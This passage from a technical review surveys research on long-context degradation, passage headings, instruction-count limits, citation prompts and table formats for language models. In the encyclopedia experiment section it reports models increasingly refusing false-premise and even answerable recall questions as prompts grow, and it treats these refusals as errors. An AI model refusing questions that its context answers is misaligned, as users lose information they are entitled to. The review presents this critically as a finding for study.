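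Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received in the eight attention heads that normally focused on it most. Depending on the model, this explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the added text hurt performance, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not change the attention to see whether the answers changed, so the link may not be entirely causal.

### When the model can find the evidence and still fails

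A longer prompt may also make a model worse at using evidence it can find. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by splitting short problems into evidence and a question and putting irrelevant text between them. In the simplest task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the model had to add three of them. The other tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming problems (HumanEval).

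In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B copied 97% of the multiple-choice questions perfectly, both without added text and with 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question. But its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0% with the essays added.

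The paper's main result is that performance fell by 13.9 to 85 percentage points, which it writes as percentages. The smallest of these drops was Mistral 7B's on the multiple-choice questions with 7,500 added tokens, and the largest was Llama's on the sums with 30,000. The range leaves out Llama's drops in mathematics, which were only 5.4 to 12.3 points.

Du and colleagues then used three tests to check whether the essays were distracting the models:

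- They replaced the essays with spaces, which carry almost no information.
- They put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence came immediately before the question.
- They kept the filler between the evidence and the question but masked it, so that attention gave it no weight. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, but their positions were still thousands of tokens apart.

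The table shows the change in percentage points when the researchers added 30,000 tokens of filler. The accuracy without filler comes from the essay test and was up to about 6 points lower in some of the other tests.

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Perfect copying, essays | Accuracy, essays | Accuracy, spaces between | Accuracy, spaces before | Accuracy, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
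| Llama, sums | 96.0% | −17.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, mathematics | 87.8% | −10.1 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 63.2% | 0.0 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, programming | 57.3% | −10.8 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0% | −1.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 70.6% | −10.7 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
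| Mistral, multiple choice | 54.1% | −28.9 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8% | +9.5 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Retrieval was imperfect in some rows, but copying usually declined much less than accuracy did. With the essays added, Mistral copied the programming tasks more reliably than it did without them, but solved none of the tasks.

On the sums, replacing the essays with spaces reduced Llama's loss from 85 points to 48, and moving the evidence next to the question reduced it to 20. So distraction and distance seem to account for most of the damage on this task. On the multiple-choice questions, the same changes reduced the loss only from 24 points to 19.

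In one failure, the problem stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 equals x2 + 46. Without filler, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces added, it correctly worked out that x2 is 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

With one exception, commercial models lost much less accuracy when the researchers added spaces. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o fell by 7 points on mathematics and 1 on multiple choice, and it still got every sum right. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on mathematics. The exception was Claude, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on multiple choice. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so Claude was probably failing to answer in the required form. The paper also prints identical figures for Claude on sums and programming, which is almost certainly a mistake.

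### Is length itself to blame?

Masking is a poor way to isolate length because, as Liu explains, it leaves a long gap in the position numbering, which models never encounter in training. In the secret-code test with 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time when the neutral filler was visible and only 48% to 54% when it was masked. Since the filler itself was harmless, the masking caused the drop. There is a hint of this in the table above too, where Llama lost more on programming with masked filler than with visible spaces.

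Filler made of spaces also affects accuracy. Liu added about 4,000 tokens of filler to multiple-choice questions for the same Qwen model. It answered 59.1% correctly without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with spaces. Spaces, which Du and colleagues chose as the least distracting filler, were the most harmful of the three. This may be because long runs of spaces are probably rare in training text.

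These objections don't explain the whole effect. Du and colleagues also found large losses with ordinary essays, and Liu did not test visible neutral text on multiple-choice questions beyond about 4,000 tokens. But the essay test can't separate length from distraction, so the evidence that length alone causes the decline is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

Later studies suggest that the effect of longer context depends on the task. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many items to process in one prompt. With the number of items held fixed, padding them with noise more than doubled the prompt's length but hardly changed the success rate. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) studied logic proofs and varied proof depth separately from context length. Increasing either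 one lowered accuracy by a comparable amount.

Models that reason before answering may also reason less when the prompt is long. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer additions by 50%. Accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard mathematics problems, perhaps because those are the ones that need the reasoning.

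*CL-bench* (2026), which tests how well models learn new material from their context, fits this explanation. Every model did worse as the context grew. Higher reasoning effort often made little difference below 4,000 tokens, but it helped more models at greater lengths. Longer contexts in this test also contain more to learn, so they would probably be harder even if length had no effect of its own.

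### Reciting the evidence first

As a simple remedy, Du and colleagues propose asking the model to copy the relevant passages word for word, then having it answer from a new prompt that contains only those passages and the question. In one of their examples, the question is what type of film *500 Years Later* and *Manson* both are. The model copies the short descriptions of the two films from the collection, then answers "Documentary film" when given the second prompt.

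Having Mistral copy the problem into a shorter prompt before solving it raised its accuracy on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7% when about 26,000 tokens of essays had been added. Accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no added text, so the shorter prompt can't be the only benefit. Copying the problem may help the model in the same way that writing out intermediate steps does.

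The gains were much smaller for a stronger model on a more realistic test. GPT-4o used collections of documents to answer questions in RULER, a set of long-context tests. On the harder of two question sets, recitation raised its accuracy from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On the easier set, recitation made no difference at 128,000 tokens.

Recitation needs at least one extra call to the model, and it works only if the model copies the right passages. If the model leaves out a document when copying, it can't recover it in the second prompt. Recitation also wouldn't have fixed the Treasury errors if the model had copied the statement for the wrong year. A developer who can identify the right record by its date or number can avoid that problem more reliably by removing the other records first.

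Cutting context to remove distractors may also remove evidence. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compared simply cutting prompts short with removing only the distracting parts, using three Claude models and GPT-5.5. On every benchmark, the two methods led to different conclusions about whether less context helps, sometimes opposite ones. Worse results with shorter prompts therefore don't establish that the extra text was useful, since the cut may have removed the answer.

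### A fictional encyclopedia of up to 512,000 tokens

Researchers have usually studied context length without varying the layout of the text. One experiment in *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) varied both. A program generated facts about 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, such as the name of a system's star or a guild's founding year. No model could have learned these facts in training, so a correct answer had to come from the context.

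Eliav wrote the same facts in four layouts: Markdown with headings and bullet points, the same lines as plain text, ordinary prose, and Markdown tables. The prompts had six nominal sizes, from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Tables came closest to these sizes. The largest prompt was 511,985 tokens as tables but 374,446 as plain text.

There were three kinds of question:

- Recall questions asked for a fact in the text, such as the name of a system's star.
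- False-premise questions stated a wrong value and asked whether it was right. For example, the user might give a star's width as 500 thousand kilometres when the text gives 412.
- Absent-fact questions asked for something that the text did not contain.

For each combination of model, size and layout, Eliav used 20 questions of each kind and asked each one three times. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were tested at all six sizes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, were tested only up to 128,000 tokens because their context windows are smaller. A program scored the answers, so no judge model could bias the results.

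With contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly, whatever the layout. Differences appeared starting at 128,000 tokens. The table shows the cases where results clearly differed between layouts or the model was near its limit.

| Model and nominal size | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
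| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 | 100.0% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% |

No layout was best in every case. Plain text was by far the worst for Claude Haiku at 128,000 tokens and the best for Sonnet 5 at 512,000. The paper's text misdescribes some of the rankings. For example, it describes tables as the worst or joint worst for Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens, but they came second in the paper's own figures. Tables did not come last in any of these five cases, though they use about 37% more tokens than plain text.

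Most of the smaller differences mean little. Each percentage is based on 60 answers, three for each of 20 questions, so getting one question wrong all three times lowers it by 5 points. Gemini's scores differ between layouts by barely more than that. Claude Haiku's 48-point gap is much too large to explain this way, and prompt length can't explain it either, because plain text was the shortest layout.

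Comparing prompt sizes is also risky because each size had its own questions. With Markdown, Gemini's score rose from 90% to 100% as the prompt doubled in length, but the rise came from the change of questions. On a fixed set of 20 questions that Eliav repeated at every size, Gemini scored near 100% at both lengths. The fixed set is limited because its answers are always near the beginning, since the questions cover facts from the smallest prompt and each larger prompt begins with the same text.

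#### More refusals, no invented facts

None of the models invented an answer to an absent-fact question in 5,760 attempts. They also rarely agreed with a false premise, doing so at most 8.3% of the time for any combination of model, prompt size and layout. But as the prompts grew, the models refused to answer the false-premise questions more often.

| Model | 2,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
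|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

These refusals are mistakes, because the text contained the true value. They also affected recall. With Markdown at 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 failed a third of the recall questions, and in three-quarters of those failures it replied that the information was insufficient. Plain text may have ranked first at that size partly because it led to fewer refusals. A needless refusal usually harms a user less than an invented fact, but the user still doesn't get an answer that the document contains.

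The test counts any refusal of an absent-fact question as correct, so a model could avoid inventing facts by refusing almost everything. Claude Haiku was not doing this at 2,000 tokens, where it invented nothing and refused none of the false-premise questions. Over-refusal is harder to rule out at greater lengths, but Haiku's refusals were still selective. At 64,000 tokens it answered nearly every recall question correctly while refusing 70% of the false-premise questions, so it could find facts in the text but became reluctant to answer when a question contained a wrong value.

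The material also made missing facts fairly easy to notice. Every solar system had the same few attributes, and because the places were invented, the models could not have learned tempting answers about them in training. The open models that Chen and colleagues tested did much worse on near-miss questions, where the context contained a plausible detail of the wrong kind.

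## How should documents and instructions be arranged in a prompt?

A good arrangement mostly makes clear where each piece of text comes from. The best-supported choice is to give each passage a short heading with its source, date and subject, which helps a lot when documents resemble one another. Cutting documents at section boundaries helps a little, and a short list of instructions is much easier for a model to follow than a long one. The evidence for other choices is thinner. Most studies of dividing and labelling documents measured whether a search found the right passage, which doesn't guarantee a better answer.

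### Passage size

Longer passages are more likely to keep a statement together with the text that explains it, such as a figure and the sentence that says what it measures, but they also fill more of the prompt with irrelevant material.

In *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Stenzel and colleagues (2025) gave a small Mistral model two Wikipedia passages per question and varied the passages' length from 48 to 192 tokens. Length made little difference. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a score for overlap with the reference answers stayed between 23.9 and 24.5 out of 100. This may be because the passages, whatever their length, contained little that the model needed. On MMLU, the other question set, the model scored 64.6 for factual accuracy without any passages and 63.7 with them.

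Where a program cuts the text seems to matter more. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) compares passages cut at fixed intervals with passages cut at section boundaries, both averaging about 250 tokens. The researchers removed the original headings, then had a Gemma model find the boundaries and write section titles. The table shows a search score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the top ten passages cover more of the evidence and rank it earlier.

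| How the researchers prepared the passages | Wikipedia articles | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 0.362 | 0.098 |
| Fixed length, with a generated description | 0.391 | 0.114 |
| Cut at section boundaries | 0.403 | 0.117 |
| Cut at section boundaries, with headings from other documents | 0.403 | 0.109 |
| Cut at section boundaries, with their own headings | 0.413 | 0.125 |

Splitting documents at better places improved search two to four times as much as adding headings did. The study used headings borrowed from other documents as a control, because any added text changes the embeddings that semantic search compares. The borrowed headings didn't help, so the benefit of the real headings must come from their content. All these gains are small, and the study didn't test the answers a model would give.

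Splitting a document by section can fail badly if the program misidentifies a section. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a system for answering questions about company filings, divides each filing into its standard sections and then into passages of about 220 words. Each section heading appears twice in a US annual report, in the table of contents and in the body. The first version of the program picked the wrong heading for Nvidia's risk factors and extracted only 40 characters. When the developers made it choose the heading followed by the most text, it extracted 114,916.

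### A heading on each passage

A passage that reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter" doesn't name the company or the quarter, so a search for ACME's results in the second quarter of 2023 may miss it. If the search does find it, the model can't determine from the passage whether it applies.

This example comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a post from September 2024. Contextual retrieval adds a short description to each passage before indexing:

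1. A model, at the time Claude 3 Haiku, receives the whole document and one passage from it.
2. It writes a description of 50 to 100 tokens that places the passage in the document, such as "This chunk is from an SEC filing on ACME corp's performance in Q2 2023".
3. A program puts the description in front of the passage.
4. It indexes the result for search by meaning and for BM25, a method that looks for exact words and gives more weight to rare ones.

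Anthropic measured how many of the relevant documents were missing from the top 20 results, averaged over collections of code, fiction and scientific papers.

| Search method | Relevant documents missed |
|---|---|
| Passages without descriptions | 5.7% |
| Descriptions added, search by meaning | 3.7% |
| Descriptions added, search by meaning and BM25 | 2.9% |
| The same, with reranking | 1.9% |

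In reranking, a second model scores the first 150 results against the question and keeps the best 20. BM25 and reranking also help without descriptions, so the widely quoted reductions of 49% and 67% are not due to the descriptions alone. The 35% reduction, from 5.7% to 3.7%, is a fairer measure of the descriptions' contribution.

Gains were smaller in later tests. In *Reconstructing Context* (2025), Merola and Singh tested descriptions on a fifth of NFCorpus, a medical search collection. For fixed-length passages, a ranking score out of 1 rose from 0.303 to 0.312 with ordinary search, and from 0.289 to 0.317 with BM25 and reranking.

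*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared eight ways of preparing documents and found that generated descriptions rarely beat simple passages by a significant margin. In one test on a million Wikipedia pages, the top 100 results included 94.7% of the relevant pages with plain passages, 94.3% with generated descriptions and 95.0% with only the page title added. But the team checked whether the search found the right page, not the right passage, so it could have missed some of the descriptions' benefit. Wikipedia passages also tend to name their subject, which leaves less for a description to add.

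Adding a title costs almost nothing, while writing descriptions requires a model call for every passage. Caspari and colleagues estimate that the descriptions cost $9.60 to $14.73 for 10,000 Wikipedia pages, or very roughly $1,000 to $1,500 for a million. Storing the repeated document text between calls would reduce the cost.

Descriptions also take up room in the prompt. When Kuehlkamp and colleagues limited the retrieved text to 512 tokens, passages with descriptions covered less of the evidence than plain ones, 16.7% against 18.7% on Wikipedia. A program can avoid this by searching with the descriptions and then leaving them out of the prompt, but then the model isn't told which company or quarter the passage is about.

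Including surrounding text in a passage's index entry can help or hurt search, depending on whether the search covers a whole collection or a single document. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that it generally improves search across a collection. Kuehlkamp and colleagues cite research in which it made search within a single document worse, perhaps because it makes passages from the same document look more alike.

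#### When documents are nearly identical

Headings help most in collections of similar documents. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched 362 non-disclosure agreements, which are mostly standard wording apart from names and dates. More than 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong agreement. Adding a summary of the whole document, about 150 characters long, to each of its passages greatly reduced these errors. A simple request for a summary worked better than a prompt designed with legal experts.

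Anthropic had also tried general document summaries and found very limited gains. The collections probably explain the difference, since a summary adds little if the passages already look different from each other.

The facts that identify a company report are already available, so no model has to write them. In *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026) split 25 annual reports from five technology companies into 4,490 passages and added a line before each one with details such as the company, type of form, section and year. The table shows results for 120 questions, half general and half more detailed, with two models that turn text into numbers for searching.

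| Search model and questions | Support in top five, no heading | Support in top five, heading | No support found, no heading | No support found, heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general | 33.3% | 55.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| OpenAI, detailed | 31.7% | 65.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| BGE-M3, general | 26.7% | 61.7% | 30.0% | 3.3% |
| BGE-M3, detailed | 33.3% | 58.3% | 31.7% | 5.0% |

Each row covers only 60 questions, but the gains are large and appear in all four rows. The company and year helped most, and section titles added only a little. Putting the same line after the passage helped less than putting it before.

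This test favoured headings because the questions concerned a particular company and year. Even so, none of the first five passages supported the answer for 35% to 45% of the questions.

### How many passages, and in what order

Including more passages makes the prompt more likely to contain the evidence, but it also adds distractors. Anthropic compared 5, 10 and 20 passages and found that 20 worked best. For Li and colleagues' small model, going from two passages to five raised the TruthfulQA overlap score only from 23.9 to 24.6. Taking the most relevant sentences from many documents helped slightly more, with a score of 25.5 for 80 sentences from 80 documents.

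A program can also narrow the search to certain sections before it ranks passages, but this is risky if it has to guess which sections are relevant. Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested a search that chose the five most promising sections and then looked for passages only in those. On the research papers, which had about 22,000 sections, those five contained any of the evidence for only 17% to 20% of the questions. The search score fell on both collections.

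Filtering is safer when the question states the company and year, because the program can match them exactly. FinVeriQA limits its search to one company, its latest filing and the relevant section. This works for questions about the present. A question about an earlier year needs a different filter, because this one would discard the right report.

The choice of passages probably matters more than their order, since position had little effect on large models in the tests described in the previous section. Keeping passages from one document in their original order is a sensible default, because later sentences often refer back to earlier ones. Kuehlkamp and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Laitenberger, Manning and Liu in which a simple system that kept the original order matched or beat more elaborate ones. The systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect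 of order.

### Tags, the question and the instructions

A heading helps only if the model can tell which text it belongs to. Developers often mark the start and end of each document with tags, as Anthropic did in the prompt that generated its descriptions. Anthropic also suggests keeping a description visibly separate from the passage, so that the model doesn't mistake the description for source text. Tags fail if the document already contains them, so a program should remove or replace those copies before adding its own.

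The exact form of the marks seems to matter little. In *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-14B the facts of mathematics problems in several layouts. A numbered list worked as well as tags. Without numbers, accuracy stayed the same, but the model wrote about 13% more before answering. The test used short lists of facts, so it is only indirect evidence about long documents.

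A short question uses few tokens, so a developer can put it both before and after the documents. A model reads each token using only the text before it, so a question at the start can affect how it reads the documents. A question at the end is close to where the answer begins, and in tests by Du and colleagues, some models lost much less accuracy when the evidence came directly before the question. The case for using both positions is inferred from how attention works, though, so a developer should test it on the model in use.

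#### How many rules a model can follow

Prompts tend to accumulate rules about tone, length, format and sources. In a separate experiment from the one on the fictional encyclopedia, Eliav tested how many rules a model can follow at once. Five models wrote short essays from prompts containing 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and the table shows the share of essays that followed all of them.

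| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

By 80 rules, the rate was zero or close to it for every model. Eliav describes it as zero for all of them, but Gemini wrote 3 perfect essays out of 160 and Qwen 27B wrote 1. Formatting the rules as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table made no difference to this collapse.

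A model can score zero even if it follows most of the rules. If it follows each rule with an independent probability *p*, the chance that it follows all *n* is *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 95%, that chance is about 60% for 10 rules but less than 2% for 80.

Eliav also moved the rules into the user's message from the system prompt, a separate block of instructions that developers send ahead of it. With 160 rules, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It fell by 8.7 points for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and didn't clearly change for Sonnet, so neither placement was best for every model.

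Layout had a large effect on only one model, Gemini. With 40 rules, its compliance rate was 18 points lower when the rules were in prose than when they were in plain text. Many of its replies to the prose version contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model checking the rules.

The experiment didn't measure hallucination, but a rule against inventing facts competes with the other rules in the prompt. A program can enforce a word limit or a required closing sentence after the model has answered, which leaves the model fewer rules to follow. Eliav recommends a redesign at around 40 rules, such as splitting them across several steps, but hasn't tested whether splitting helps.

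### Asking for citations

Asking a model to cite its sources makes an answer easier to check, but a real source may not support the claim. In *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023) asked seven OpenAI models questions with and without supplied text, adding the instruction "Provide details and include sources in the answer". They measured hallucination by counting the web addresses in the answers and checking whether each one loaded, which doesn't show whether the page supports the claim.

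| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,715 | 1,715 |
| Web addresses in the answers | 2,445 | 48 |
| Addresses that loaded | 840 | 12 |
| Addresses that did not load | 1,605 | 36 |
| Share that did not load | 66% | 75% |
| Bad addresses per 100 prompts | 94 | 2 |

Bad addresses fell by 98% because the models gave far fewer addresses overall. The addresses they still gave were no more reliable. The share that were bad rose from 66% to 75%, though with only 48 addresses the rise could be chance.

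The supplied text matched the question in only 245 of the 1,715 prompts. In most of the others, the models replied that the text didn't fit the question, so they had no reason to cite a website. The experiment therefore mainly shows that irrelevant context made these models decline, and provides little evidence on whether relevant context made their answers more accurate.

Feldman and colleagues also put a numbered tag, such as "(source 3626)", after every sentence of the supplied text. When the text matched the question, 244 of the 245 answers included at least one of these tags, and the researchers counted them all as correct. They report an overall 99.88% reduction in hallucination, but this figure compares 1,605 bad addresses with two unusual uses of tags. It doesn't measure how often statements were false.

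A valid source tag shows only that the model copied a number from the prompt. When the researchers told models to ignore the text and write a poem about kittens, the models put real source tags on the invented lines.

A stricter approach is to ask the model to copy the sentence that supports each claim. A program can then search for that sentence in the cited document and reject the answer if it isn't there. This resembles the recitation method that Du and colleagues proposed, but here the copied text is used to check the answer. The search catches invented quotations, but a person or another model still has to judge whether a genuine quotation supports the claim.

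The prompt should also tell the model what to do when the answer is missing. In Mohammadi's small test, this instruction sharply reduced unsupported claims. The exact wording may matter less than having a sensible instruction. In tests by Li and colleagues, three helpful prompts had overlap scores on TruthfulQA within one point of each other, while two prompts designed to mislead the model scored about 15 points lower.

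### Extracting facts or summarising first

When the source is long or wordy, a model can first reduce it to the facts that matter and then answer from those. Struppek and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems. In one of their examples, an apple costs $2, a pear costs one and a half times as much, and Eve wants to eat more healthily. The method, Focused Chain-of-Thought, has two steps:

1. A model lists the relevant facts without solving the problem. Here it keeps the two prices and the question about the total cost, and drops Eve's diet.
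2. A model receives only this list and reasons from it, citing each fact by number.

Qwen3 models then wrote two to three times fewer tokens before answering, with similar accuracy except for the smallest model. On MATH-500, the average for Qwen3-32B fell from about 4,400 tokens to 2,300. The accuracy measure counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right, so it could hide a drop in how often a single attempt succeeds.

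The list also prevented one kind of unfaithful answer. When a problem contained an unusually large number, models working from the original text sometimes treated it as a typo and changed it. With the list, they identified the number as unusual but used it as given.

Extraction can lose details that the answer depends on. Sometimes the list left out an instruction to answer in per cent, so the model wrote 0.05 instead of 5%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, produced a list in the required form less than 2% of the time. Giving Qwen3-14B the original problem as well as the list raised its accuracy by 0.8 points, and it still wrote about 41% fewer tokens than with the problem alone. For documents, keeping the source passage next to the extracted facts seems an easy precaution, though the study covered only mathematics and did not measure hallucination in general.

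If a document is too long for the context window, a model can summarise it in stages, first each part and then the partial summaries together. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which reports work from 2023, identifies two weaknesses in this method. Details can disappear when the model summarises each part, and if a key fact is split between two parts, neither summary captures it. For example, one part of a report might give a profit figure and the next might explain that it includes the sale of a factory.

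When a document is summarized in stages, the final step can't recover what an earlier summary left out. Staged summaries are therefore better suited to questions about the whole document, such as its main themes. For questions about a single figure, searching the original text is safer. If a developer needs staged summaries, overlapping the parts and keeping page numbers next to figures should make losses less likely and easier to trace.

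### An example with two annual reports

Annual reports from the same company are a good test of a prompt's arrangement because they repeat so much wording. In the Treasury statements study from the previous section, models sometimes used the wrong year's statement even when the right one was in the prompt.

The headings alone can't prevent every error of this kind, because the year on a report's cover is not the year of every number inside. As *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) explains, a report repeats figures from earlier years, sometimes after the company has changed what a line includes. For example, two consecutive Apple reports each cover three years and have two of them in common.

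The prompt below uses an invented company, and the headings of its two reports differ only in the year.

```
Use only the two reports below to answer the question at the end.

<report id="A">
Company: Northfield Tools
Document: Annual report for the year ending 31 December 2023
Section: Results of operations

Revenue for the year was $412 million, compared with $398 million
the year before. Hand tools accounted for most of the growth.
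</report>

<report id="B">
Company: Northfield Tools
Document: Annual report for the year ending 31 December 2024
Section: Results of operations

Revenue for the year was $431 million, compared with $405 million
the year before. Hand tools accounted for most of the growth.
Revenue for both years now excludes delivery charges.
</report>

Question: What was Northfield Tools' revenue in 2023?

1. After each figure, give the letter of the report and copy the
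   sentence that contains the figure.
2. If the reports give different figures for 2023, give both, with
   any explanation in the reports.
3. If the reports do not contain the answer, say what is missing.
```

The first line limits the model to the supplied text and tells it that a question will follow. The tags keep each heading with its own passage. The letters A and B give the model something short to cite, and, unlike "2023" and "2024", they can't be mistaken for the year of a figure.

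Without the headings, both passages would begin "Revenue for the year was", and nothing would connect either one to 2023. Each passage is also long enough to include the explanation of its revenue figure. If the program had cut report B after its second sentence, the model would have received the $405 million figure without the note about delivery charges.

The reports are in date order, so the original figure comes before the revised one. The question comes after the reports, near where the model starts its answer. The prompt has only three numbered rules, which all the models in Eliav's test should be able to handle.

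A good answer gives $412 million from report A and adds that report B shows $405 million because it excludes delivery charges. The first rule lets a program confirm that both quoted sentences exist, and the second stops the model from giving one figure without mentioning the other. The third matters if someone asks about 2021, which neither passage covers.

These choices come from separate experiments, so their benefits may not add up when they are used together. The prompt also depends on what the search finds. If the search had found only report B, the model could have answered $405 million and supported it with a genuine quotation. A program can guard against this by checking that one of the headings matches the year in the question before it calls the model.

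## Which text format should be used for tables and records?

For a simple table with one row of column names, CSV or Markdown is a sensible default. Both are short, and in tests from 2026, models read them about as accurately as longer formats. Format matters more for tables with merged cells or records inside records, and it can matter a great deal for a model trained on one particular format. But the type of question and the size of the table usually affect accuracy more than format. Most of this research measures how accurately models read tables, not how often they invent things.

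### One table in four formats

CSV (comma-separated values) puts the column names on the first line and each row on a line of its own:

```
branch,books,visits_per_day
Harbour,41000,820
Mill Lane,18500,310
Station,27200,640
```

A Markdown table has the same layout, with marks between the cells and a line under the names:

```
| branch | books | visits_per_day |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 41000 | 820 |
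| Mill Lane | 18500 | 310 |
| Station | 27200 | 640 |
```

JSON, which programs commonly use to exchange data, turns each row into a record and puts the column name before every value:

```
[{"branch":"Harbour","books":41000,"visits_per_day":820},
{"branch":"Mill Lane","books":18500,"visits_per_day":310},
{"branch":"Station","books":27200,"visits_per_day":640}]
```

The same rows can also be sentences:

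```
The Harbour branch has 41,000 books and 820 visits per day.
The Mill Lane branch has 18,500 books and 310 visits per day.
The Station branch has 27,200 books and 640 visits per day.
```

All four versions contain the same nine values, but they differ in what appears next to each value. In CSV and Markdown, a value is next to other values from its row, and its column name is at the top of the table. To interpret 310, a model has to match the third value in the row with the third column name. That is easy here, but in a table of 500 rows the name may be thousands of tokens away.

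JSON and sentences keep each value beside its label, so a row still makes sense when a program retrieves it alone. A CSV row retrieved alone makes sense only if the program adds the column names back. But JSON and sentences also put more text between the visit counts (820, 310 and 640), which might make it harder to compare branches.

### What repeated names cost

CSV lists each column name once, while JSON repeats it in every row. A table with 100 rows and five columns therefore has 5 column names in CSV and 500 in JSON.

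Deekeswar (2026), in *ONTO*, generated 1,000 sensor readings that took up 79,774 tokens as JSON. Deekeswar estimates that the field names used about 42,000 of these tokens and the values about 14,000. The paper elsewhere gives about 24,000 for the names, so the breakdown is rough, but the names used more tokens than the values on either figure. On three such datasets, YAML, which replaces much of JSON's punctuation with indentation but still repeats the names, used only 1% to 6% fewer tokens than JSON. ONTO, a format Deekeswar designed, writes each name once, followed by all the values in that column, and used 46% to 51% fewer.

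Nandakishore (2026), in *JTON*, counted the tokens in three more realistic collections:

| Format | Tweets | GitHub events | Stock trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON with indentation | 4,166 | 1,388 | 1,023 |
| Compact JSON | 3,673 | 968 | 643 |
| YAML | 1,916 | 1,185 | 840 |
| Markdown | 1,430 | 792 | 505 |
| CSV | 1,303 | 688 | 408 |

Removing the line breaks and indentation from JSON loses no information, and it saved 30% on the GitHub events and 37% on the trades. CSV saved another 29% and 37% compared with compact JSON.

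For the tweets, YAML needed about half as many tokens as compact JSON even though it also repeats every name, so repeated names can't explain most of JSON's total. The software may have written each non-English character in JSON as a code of six or more characters, as some programs do. Developers can usually turn this off.

Counting tokens with the model's own tokenizer is safer than estimating them. Nandakishore's formula assumes that JSON uses about three tokens of punctuation for every value, in addition to the column name. But on 1,000 employee records with four columns, writing the column names only once saved just one token or so per value, probably because tokenizers merge common runs of JSON punctuation into single tokens.

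### Six formats on two sets of tables

In *LTEM*, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) compared six formats on five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested CSV, Markdown, HTML (used for web pages) and LaTeX (used to typeset scientific papers). They also tested MultiMarkdown, a version of Markdown that can merge cells across columns, and LTEM, their own extension of Markdown for merged cells and layered headings.

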